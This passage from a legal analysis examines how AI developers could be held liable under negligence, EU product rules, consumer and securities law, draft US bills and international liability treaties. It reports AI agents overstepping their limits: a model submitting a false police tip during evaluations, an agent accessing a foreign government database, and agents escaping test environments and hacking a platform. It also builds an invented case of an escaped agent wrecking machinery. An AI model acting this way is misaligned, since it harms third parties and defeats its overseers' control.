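A weak shared promise may help defendants more than claimants. If sixteen companies agree to light testing, a developer that did light testing will show the agreement to the jury. A court can still find the whole industry careless, as Hand did, but compliance still helps a defendant. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse to award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, against defendants that met the relevant standards. If judges held AI engineers to the customs of their profession, weak commitments would protect defendants even more.

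Companies may also promise less to avoid being sued. Anthropic's thinner compliance document in California suggests that legal exposure can have this effect, although the threat there was a fine. Fear of liability may even discourage a company from looking for dangers, since a memo recording one could become evidence against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues raised this concern in 2024, and Ramakrishnan now considers it serious enough to make liability partly counterproductive.

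Kierans and colleagues reply that good records protect careful developers by showing that they did their work properly. That helps only companies whose records make them look good. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or could treat such work as evidence of reasonable care. Legislatures could also impose strict liability for certain risks, so that a company gained nothing by remaining ignorant. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules would solve the problem adequately without regulation, which would also require legislation.

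Even a vague promise can show that a company knew of a risk, and a definite one can show that a precaution was feasible. The Seoul text repeatedly uses the phrase "as appropriate", so one could object that it sets no standard. Choi makes the same complaint about NIST's framework, which leaves the choice of thresholds to human judgement and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risk. But "reasonable care" is vague too, and courts rely on expert witnesses to give it content.

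Even a later promise might be useful. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a federal appeals court let the claimant use a standard published after the product was made, to show that a safer design had been feasible. Similarly, a promise made in November 2026 to build shutdown mechanisms might help show what a developer could have built a year earlier, though not what it knew then.

Promises do little to make harm easier to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model, and several other companies may stand between the model's developer and the criminal. Public incident reports could help if companies made them detailed enough. Ramakrishnan notes that California bars defendants from arguing as a defence that the AI acted autonomously. The claimant still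 has to connect the model to the harm, however.

A commitment cannot make a company pay more in damages than it owns. If Northgate were worth $300 million, the evaluation would cost it $2 million but save it at most $1.5 million in expected damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept this limit and recommend regulation to deal with it, possibly alongside compulsory insurance.

### What courts have decided so far

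No court appears to have relied on a voluntary safety commitment, from a summit or elsewhere, to decide whether an AI developer took reasonable care. The closest example in Hurwitz and Lu's article involves a voluntary engineering standard. In Benavides v. Tesla, a Florida case about a fatal crash, Tesla wanted to cite an industry classification of driving automation to show that its system needed a driver's full attention. The claimants argued that this would unfairly prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed it. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025.

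Few cases about general-purpose models have reached trial. After her 14-year-old son's suicide, a mother sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence claim to proceed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided what reasonable care required. English courts also have little precedent to rely on, since few AI cases of any kind have reached them, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

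Many of the American lawsuits concern chatbots and their users' mental health, whereas the Seoul commitments deal with severe risks such as weapons and loss of control. So a lawyer acting for a bereaved family will probably find a company's own safety policy more useful than anything it signed at a summit.

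## Defective products and broken promises

Some claims don't depend on whether the developer was careless. In a product liability case, the court examines the model and decides whether it was safe enough. In consumer and securities cases, it examines what the company told its customers or investors. Summit texts could matter to both kinds of claim, which would compensate different people for different losses.

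### What the EU's new product rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit, so the summits did not prompt it.

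The directive settles an old argument by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so the publisher of an e-book is not liable under the directive for a dangerous recipe in it. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice counts as information or as a defect in the software.

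Free and open-source software is outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially. A firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Large companies that give away model weights will probably dispute whether they do so commercially, especially if the free model attracts paying customers to other services.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data, but not for property or data used purely for work. They can't claim for purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination alone. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital network, the hospitals would recover nothing, but a patient injured as a result might have a claim.

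National law cannot cap these payments. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the 2026 Paris Declaration, which includes a clause on clarifying responsibility for large-scale damages, but they could not carry out that clause by limiting what injured people recover under the directive. They could still limit claims by businesses.

### When a model is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts look at the expectations of the public at large and consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, any ability to learn after release, and official safety requirements. A long list of warnings does not make a defective product safe. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its rules and guide judges, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for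 the harm that behaviour causes. A developer that said it could not predict what its model would do would therefore have a poor defence.

The directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances, so a claimant could cite the Seoul commitments. If sixteen leading companies have announced that they assess models for severe risks before release, the public may fairly expect that a model they release has been assessed. This argument works best against a company that advertises its promise, because the way a manufacturer presents a product affects what people expect of it.

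Binding rules help claimants much more. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

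Breaking a promise made at the Seoul summit does not by itself shift the burden of proof to the company, but it would if a legislature had made the promise a mandatory product safety requirement. It is uncertain whether the duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act count as product safety requirements. If they do, the Act would help victims get compensation, even though it gives them no right to it.

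When technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

The directive suits accidents better than crimes. Its recitals explain foreseeable use by referring to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which is a poor description of asking a model to design a nerve agent. A manufacturer stays fully liable when a criminal exploits a security flaw in its product, but a model that does what a criminal asks may have no such flaw. The claimant would then have to argue that the missing safeguard was itself the defect. Many of the risks in the Seoul commitments involve this kind of misuse. A claim would be much easier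 to make if a model escaped its operator's control.

### Getting hold of the evidence

A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require a company to compile documents that do not yet exist.

The Seoul commitments could be useful at this stage because a lawyer can request the promised assessment of a particular model against a particular threshold. A judge is more likely to grant that than a general request for everything about safety.

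This would partly answer a complaint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups made to US senators in September, that neither lawmakers nor the public had any meaningful insight into whether AI companies follow their own safety commitments. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), says that records produced for accountability can make lawsuits easier to bring. It adds that developers can benefit too, since they learn which processes are defensible.

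### Could summit science narrow a defence?

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The summits' scientific work could make this defence harder for AI developers to use, even though it seems well suited to an industry whose products behave in ways their makers did not expect.

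1. The test is objective. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a developer gains nothing by not having read a report.
2. The knowledge has to be accessible. In a 1997 case between the Commission and the United Kingdom, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice suggested that research published only in Chinese, in a local Manchurian journal, might not be. The International AI Safety Report is free, online and well known to every frontier developer.
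3. The knowledge must make the defect discoverable. A general warning that models can help hackers does not identify a flaw in one model. But in 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The industry knew that reused bottles could have hairline cracks, so it did not matter that nobody could have found this one. If judges treat hidden capabilities like hairline cracks, a general warning may be enough.
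4. A published test is better evidence still. If the international network of AI institutes describes a test that reveals a dangerous behaviour, a developer can hardly prove that the behaviour was undiscoverable.
5. Knowledge keeps counting after release. The relevant period includes the time in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. A test published in June 2027 could therefore count against a model that went on sale in January and was still running on the company's servers. In negligence, a later publication counts for much less on this point.

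If the signatories of the 2026 Paris Declaration publish their evaluation results as promised, those results could weaken the defence even for companies that never signed, such as Google and Meta, because the test is objective. This is probably the most direct way a summit text could affect European liability without new legislation.

The effect has limits. Results that a company shares confidentially with a government institute may not count as accessible to its rivals, although the company itself could not plausibly claim ignorance. The International AI Safety Report also explains how tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and defendants will quote those passages. Manufacturers have seldom won with this defence anyway. Some states exclude it altogether, and Finland will continue to do so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national progress by the law firm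 Reed Smith. Others may exclude it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies doing so.

### Late national laws

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. With less than four months until the deadline, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had draft legislation, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken early steps without publishing a draft, including France, the host of both Paris meetings. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

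A state's delay in implementing a directive matters to victims because they cannot sue a private company directly under it. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A victim who still loses out may be able to claim against the state for missing the deadline, but that is a slow and uncertain substitute for suing the developer.

### The AI Liability Directive

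On the same day in September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any loss that national law compensates, so it could have helped the hospitals that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

The proposal would have made existing rights to compensation easier to use, without creating new ones. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if the companies refused. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault led to what the AI system did. The claimant would first have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the system's output, and prove that the output caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, this presumption would have applied only if the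 judge thought the link between the fault and the output was excessively difficult to prove.

A broken summit promise would not have been enough on its own to establish fault, because the proposal defined the duty of care as a standard set by EU or national law. The Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability instead, arguing that any fault-based system would fail people harmed by general-purpose AI because they cannot see how the technology works.

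On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme for the year that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. The Paris summit ended the same day, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just warned the delegates against excessive regulation of AI. The timing looks suspicious, and Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal, suspected pressure from industry lobbyists.

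The summit probably did not cause the withdrawal. The Commission put 37 proposals on its withdrawal list, including a long-stalled regulation on electronic privacy, and officials cannot prepare such a list in two days. Governments and legislators had also argued for two years over whether the directive was needed alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive, and denied yielding to American pressure. She would have said this whether or not it was true, but her reason fits the other proposals on the list. The date looks like a coincidence, although the same concern for competitiveness shaped both the withdrawal and the summit. Evidence that officials added the directive to the list at the last minute would change that judgement.

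### Misleading customers and investors

The Seoul commitments include a promise to assess a model's risks before release. Northgate AI, the invented company that skipped an outside evaluation, now states on its website that it has made these commitments and assesses every frontier model before release. It then releases one without any assessment, and a former employee tells the press.

**American consumer law.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent, and it presumes that express claims matter. Northgate's statement would probably count as deceptive. If the company had signed in Seoul and never told customers, the case against it would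 be much weaker.

The FTC has enforced promises of this kind before. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, a voluntary arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. But the negotiators of Safe Harbor planned for the FTC to enforce it, while the Seoul commitments don't name an enforcer.

Victims of an AI accident would get little from such a case. Individuals cannot sue under section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way to get refunds in federal court. The agency can order a company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an order about its privacy promises, and the money went to the US Treasury.

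State laws are often more generous to individuals. California's highest court ruled in 2002 that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as advertising, which let a consumer's lawsuit go ahead. So a company can be sued over a claim about how it works, even if the claim isn't about anything the customer can see in the product. The mother who sued Character.AI and Google also alleged deceptive trade practices and product liability, as AI Frontiers notes, but her settlement left those claims undecided too.

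The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a rule that seems well suited to the Seoul commitments. Under article 6(2)(b), a trader misleads consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct if it has undertaken to follow the code and tells customers that it is bound. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational. The breach must also be likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

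The Seoul text arguably counts as a code of conduct, and Northgate told its customers about it. The promise to assess risks before release is firm, and a court could check whether an assessment exists. A thin assessment would be harder to challenge, because the text leaves the method largely to the company. The promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high would probably fail the test, since the company judges the risk.

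The effect on consumers is the weakest part of the claim, because few people choose a chatbot for its biosecurity tests. Those who could show that they did might get compensation, a price reduction or an end to their contract. For most, that would mean a few months' subscription fees. Business customers cannot use the rule.

**Securities law.** Investors may have more at stake. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American anti-fraud rule, shareholders must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of material fact, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If investors bought two million Northgate shares at $30 after reading the false claim, and the price fell to $24 solely because the truth came out, they could seek up to $12 million.

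Vague language protects companies from investor lawsuits. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the health insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and compliance were too general for investors to rely on. A claim based on "We take safety seriously" would fail for the same reason, but "we assess every model before release" is a statement of fact. Shareholders also have to set out specific facts before they can demand the company's documents, so they usually need a whistleblower or journalist to reveal those facts first. The rules are stricter when a company first offers shares to the public, because buyers can sue it over a false statement in its registration documents without proving intent.

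In 2010 an explosion killed 29 people at a West Virginia coal mine. Shareholders sued the owner, Massey Energy, over its public claims about safety, and the case settled for $265 million. The threat of such payments may make companies more truthful, or merely vaguer. The money compensates investors for a fall in the share price, so the people hurt by the accident need a separate claim.

### The SAFE AI Act

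American legislators are now proposing to deal with liability directly. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes further than the other frontier bills in Congress. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this liability regime ambitious.

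The sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as wanting a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", which rejects reliance on voluntary commitments. The announcement does not credit any summit, and it mentions civil penalties but not compensation. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

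A developer's liability will depend largely on whose intentions a court considers when it interprets the word "unintended". If a model attacks a bank on a criminal's instructions, the user intended the attack but the developer did not. Considering only the developer's intentions would make the developer liable for almost every misuse, while considering the user's would exclude misuse and limit liability mainly to accidents and loss of control.

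Earlier proposals avoided this problem in different ways. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill that would make developers liable to injured non-users if a model did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing by a human. Where the law requires a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the model had it unless the developer showed otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's template for a state bill (2026) would impose strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm.

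### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the incident.

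Nobody suffered an injury that a court would normally compensate. The police lost some staff time, which would be worth $30 if an officer had spent half an hour on the tip at $60 an hour. False tips can also make a public service less useful to the families who depend on it, but the harm to each family is too small for anyone to claim.

Suppose that the tip had named an innocent man, and that officers had believed it, broken down his door and injured him. The table compares this version with the original case. Its entries for the European rules are for events in an EU country, involving a model released after the new product rules began to apply.

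| Rule | The tip as it happened | The invented raid |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably nothing, because the loss is purely financial | Injury and property damage, if the man proves carelessness and causation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because a police force is not a natural person | Injury and the broken door, if the model was defective |
| US and EU consumer deception law | Nothing for the police, who bought nothing | Nothing, unless he was also a misled customer |
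| Securities law | Nothing for the police; investors could claim only over a false statement | Nothing for the man |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Liability in principle, but tiny damages | Probably his losses, depending on the final text |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Nothing, because the harm was not catastrophic | Nothing, for the same reason |

Under the Product Liability Directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. In the raid, the police's decision to act on the tip would therefore not reduce the developer's liability for damage that a defect in the model also caused. The model's internal use would not matter either, because a company that develops a product for its own use still counts as a manufacturer. The man would have to show physical injury, property damage or a medically recognised psychological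 condition, so a night in a cell would not be enough by itself.

The SAFE AI Act would help him most, because he would not have to show that Anthropic was careless or that its model was defective. He would still have to trace the tip to the model, which in the real case depended on Anthropic finding and reporting the tip.

Anthropic made the Seoul commitments, but they concern severe risks, so one false tip probably broke none of them. Damages of $30 would have given the company little reason to look for the problem sooner. The police objected to the delay, and a deadline for reporting incidents, with a penalty for missing it, would address that better than compensation would. The SAFE AI Act would require developers to report incidents, although it might not cover one this minor.

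## Harm that crosses borders: state duties and liability treaties

An American court could hear a claim between Anthropic and the Philadelphia police because both are in the United States. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. That case is harder because OpenAI and the Australian government are in different countries.

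If the intrusion had done serious damage, the people harmed could have sued OpenAI, or the Australian government could have brought a claim against the United States for failing to prevent it. Both routes are difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. Even that small claim, which never went ahead, raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and whose law should apply. Governments can settle such questions in advance by treaty, but no AI summit has produced such a treaty.

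### When a statement binds a state

A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that they intend international law to govern. Governments usually sign it and later ratify it, often with their parliament's approval. A state that breaks it owes the others reparation. A declaration can look much like a treaty, so lawyers check for signs that the states meant to be bound, such as the word "shall" and clauses on ratification, entry into force and disputes. The summit declarations have no such clauses.

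A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In 1974, while the cases were pending, French leaders said in public statements that France would end such tests after that year's series, according to the ICJ's summary of New Zealand's case.

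In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about its nuclear tests were legally binding, so the court no longer had to decide whether the tests were lawful. It reasoned that a public statement creates a legal obligation if the state making it intends to be bound. The statement can be oral, and other states don't have to offer anything in return or even reply. But judges should interpret a statement narrowly if it limits the state's freedom of action. According to *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling on the tests themselves.

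France had promised to stop one definite activity that it fully controlled. The clause on large-scale damages in the 2026 Paris Declaration makes no such promise, since governments only "recognize the need" for clearer law. Their commitment to offer whistleblower channels is closer to France's promise, but it probably wouldn't be binding either. In 1986 the ICJ refused to treat a remark by Mali's president to a news agency as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made a formal agreement in the normal way. The governments in Paris could have done the same. The rule applies only to states, so it does not cover the companies' promises.

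### The duty not to harm other states

Even a state that has made no promises has duties under customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law. One such duty is not to let people use its territory to harm other states. This duty developed through disputes about smelter fumes, naval mines and pulp mills.

A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to answer for the smelter and to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932, and an arbitration tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. It also ordered controls on the smelter.

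In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because it must have known about a minefield so close to its lookout posts and had warned nobody. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, which Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

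The Pulp Mills case of 2010 concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ said that a state must exercise due diligence, which means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them vigilantly, including against private companies. The state must also have the environmental impact assessed before a project that may seriously harm a neighbour goes ahead. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly, but it did not find that Uruguay had broken its duties to prevent pollution, and it awarded no compensation.

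Due diligence is therefore a duty to make a reasonable effort, much like the duty in negligence. For the United States to owe Australia anything, Australia would have to show that American authorities knew or should have known of the danger and could reasonably have reduced it but did not, and that serious damage followed. It would not be enough to show that OpenAI is American.

### Summit texts as evidence of diligence

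Summit texts could help to show what a diligent state knows about AI and what it does about the risks, though they are much better evidence of what it knows. The United States endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, which described models escaping human oversight. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The same panel later described how OpenAI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. A government with a frontier developer on its territory could hardly claim now that it had no warning, and Albania lost its case because it failed to warn others.

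There is less evidence of what states do. Testing a model before release might become a legal requirement, as impact assessment did, but only once most states accept it as one. The international network of testing bodies started with ten members, and the Bletchley Declaration left each country free to choose its own approach. The Call for Control might even help a defendant, because leaders who call for mandatory testing imply that it is not yet required.

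*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument combines the precautionary principle with the right to life in human rights law. Under the precautionary principle, states should not delay measures to prevent serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. The right to life obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. If this argument is right, the duty applies even without proof that extinction is likely.

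Current law only weakly supports the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours are still debated. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ said a precautionary approach might help interpret the treaty between the two countries, but that it did not reverse the burden of proof. States also owe their human rights duties mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, so the argument is weaker for victims abroad.

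A more practical obstacle is that the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has not given one. The due diligence argument would therefore be useful mainly in negotiations with these two countries, which host most frontier developers.

### What a liability treaty contains

A liability treaty avoids most of these problems because it normally makes a company pay and settles in advance questions victims would otherwise have to argue in court. The best-tested example began in 1967, when the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England and spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. At the time, compensation depended broadly on proving that the shipowner had been negligent, according to ITOPF's *Our History*. Tanker owners responded with a voluntary compensation scheme and founded ITOPF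 in 1968 to run it.

Governments took longer, adopting a convention on 29 November 1969 that entered into force on 19 June 1975, according to *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)* from IMO, the UN's shipping agency. By March 2025, 145 states had joined the amended version of 1992. The IOPC Funds, which pay claims when the shipowner's money runs out, explain how it works in their *Explanatory Note* (2025).

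Such a treaty has six main components:

- **One payer.** Victims know whom to claim from. They cannot sue a tanker's crew, pilot or charterer, except for deliberate or reckless damage, but the owner can try to recover the money from others afterwards.
- **Strict liability.** A tanker's owner can escape it only by proving one of a few exceptions.
- **A cap.** The payer owes no more than a fixed sum per accident, which makes the risk easier to insure.
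- **Compulsory insurance.** The money exists even if the payer is bankrupt. Victims of an oil spill can claim directly from the insurer.
- **A further fund.** Somebody else pays when the damage exceeds the cap.
- **A choice of courts.** Victims and defendants know where to bring and defend claims.

The table's oil figures come from IOPC Funds and its nuclear power figures from Tran. The two main nuclear liability treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960, to which many Western European countries belong, and the Vienna Convention of 1963.

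| | Oil tankers: 1992 conventions | Nuclear power: Paris Convention | Space objects: 1972 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Registered owner of the ship | Operator of the plant | State that launched the object |
| Strict liability | Yes, except for war, grave natural disasters, sabotage by others and badly maintained navigation lights | Yes, even after a terrorist attack | Yes for damage on the ground or to aircraft; in space, only for fault |
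| Amount | Cap of $6 million to $119 million, depending on the ship's size | At least €700 million | No cap |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if the ship carries over 2,000 tonnes of oil | Yes | No |
| Further funds | Raise the total to $270 million, or $997 million in 33 states | At least €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states jointly | None |
| Where claims go | Courts where the damage occurred | Courts where the accident occurred | Diplomatic channels, then a claims commission |

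The oil industry finances the additional funds for oil spill compensation. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pays a levy per tonne, so taxpayers normally contribute nothing. The main fund also pays when the shipowner is exempt from liability, for instance after sabotage, but not after an act of war.

### How the treaties have worked in real accidents

By 2025 the oil funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion, according to IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). That averages roughly $6 million per incident. No spill has yet required money from the optional third tier.

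The treaties covered much less of the damage from the tanker Prestige, which spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil when it broke up and sank off Spain in November 2002. They capped the owner's liability at €22.8 million, and the main fund brought the total to €171.5 million (IOPC Funds, 2019). Claims came to about $2.3 billion. The ship's insurer, the London P&I Club (2017), wrote that the fund's experts had assessed them at about €350 million. Even on that figure, the treaties would have covered about half of the losses. The treaty money was about a tenth of the damages Spain's Supreme Court later upheld, which were €1.57 billion for Spain and €61 million for France, according to Offshore Energy's *Court Confirms USD 1.8 Bn Prestige Oil Spill Compensation*.

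The Spanish courts also lifted the owner's cap, which the convention allows if the owner caused the damage recklessly, and ordered the insurer to pay up to $1 billion. Foo (2022) reported that Spain was still in court with the insurer two decades after the spill. The oil regime works well for ordinary spills, but after a very large one, victims may face the kind of lawsuit the regime was meant to replace.

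No major accident has yet tested the nuclear conventions. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the other countries the fallout reached. Japan had not joined either one by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, strictly liable without a cap but required only ¥120 billion of insurance. Payments have since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the state has had to advance most of the money.

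The one well-known claim under the space convention arose in January 1978, when a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The two governments had to bargain over the sum even though the convention imposes strict liability with no cap.

### An invented case: $20 billion of damage in five countries

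Suppose an AI agent built by a developer called Westmark AI escapes during a test and wrecks industrial machinery in five countries. The damage comes to $20 billion, but claimants can reach only $3 billion of the company's assets. Assume the laws of all five countries allow compensation for this kind of loss.

Without a treaty, the victims have to prove that Westmark was careless, find a court that will hear them and get the judgment enforced where the assets are. If all of them succeed and share equally, they recover 15 cents per dollar. If victims in Westmark's home country win first and use up the assets, they recover 37.5 cents per dollar and everyone else gets nothing.

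Now suppose all five countries have joined a treaty that makes Westmark strictly liable up to $5 billion and requires it to insure that amount. A state-funded tier adds another $5 billion. As with oil tankers, claimants cannot claim the company's other assets once the capped sum is available. Each claimant recovers 50 cents per dollar of loss.

| Country | Damage | No treaty, equal shares | No treaty, home victims first | With the treaty |
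|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westmark's home | $8 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Country B | $5 billion | $0.75 billion | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| Country C | $4 billion | $0.6 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
| Country D | $2 billion | $0.3 billion | 0 | $1 billion |
| Country E | $1 billion | $0.15 billion | 0 | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$20 billion** | **$3 billion** | **$3 billion** | **$10 billion** |

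The treaty more than triples what victims recover, but they still bear half of the loss. The state-funded tier would have to be $15 billion to pay everyone in full.

The treaty could also weaken deterrence by reducing Westmark's potential loss from $3 billion to little more than its premiums and its reputation. The insurer, with $5 billion at stake, has reason to inspect Westmark's safeguards and charge more if they are poor. If the treaty let victims take the company's $3 billion as well, they would recover 65 cents per dollar and Westmark would have more reason to be careful.

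### Adapting the model to AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules, based on nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for defined "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to carry insurance. The argument for holding developers liable is that they can prevent such accidents more cheaply than anyone else. Making them the only defendants and capping their liability would make the risk insurable.

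Tran sees several difficulties. A nuclear plant has one operator, usually a large company, whereas many firms may have adapted an AI system before it causes harm, some of them small and in poorer countries. Making one company pay also frees other careless companies from liability, an objection Germany and Austria raised during the drafting of the Paris Convention. A state-funded tier would also make the public bear losses from a business whose profits are private. A levy on the industry, as in the oil regime, would largely solve this last problem.

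Misuse would be the hardest point to negotiate. Under the oil convention, the owner pays nothing if someone else caused all the damage deliberately. The same exception in an AI treaty could excuse a developer whenever criminals used its model for a cyber attack, although a second fund could still pay the victims. The nuclear rule would make the developer pay even for such an attack. Developers would strongly prefer the oil rule, but the misuse risks that governments discussed at Bletchley are a good reason to resist it.

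The choice of courts matters almost as much. If an AI treaty followed the nuclear conventions, a Kenyan hospital might have to sue in the country where the developer ran its model, whereas the rule in the oil pollution conventions would let it sue in Kenya.

An AI treaty might work even if the United States stayed out. Oil tankers registered in countries outside the convention still need an insurance certificate to enter a member's port. Members of an AI treaty could similarly require a certificate before a developer sold access to its models there. Emmanuel Macron's idea of tying market access to the 2026 Paris Declaration takes the same approach. But an agent that escapes can do damage in countries where its developer sells nothing and so would not need a certificate.

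AI companies could act before governments do, as tanker owners did after the Torrey Canyon spill. Shipowners still supplement the treaties voluntarily. Under one agreement, owners of small tankers reimburse the main oil fund for compensation up to about $27 million per spill. No AI company has promised anything comparable at a summit. A joint promise to carry insurance, or to pay into a pool for victims abroad, would not need a treaty and would help those victims more than anything the companies have signed so far.

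### Proposals for an AI treaty

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it that September. A state that has signed is not bound by the whole treaty until it ratifies it. Druzin and colleagues call the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI risks, but note that it does not specifically address existential risk.

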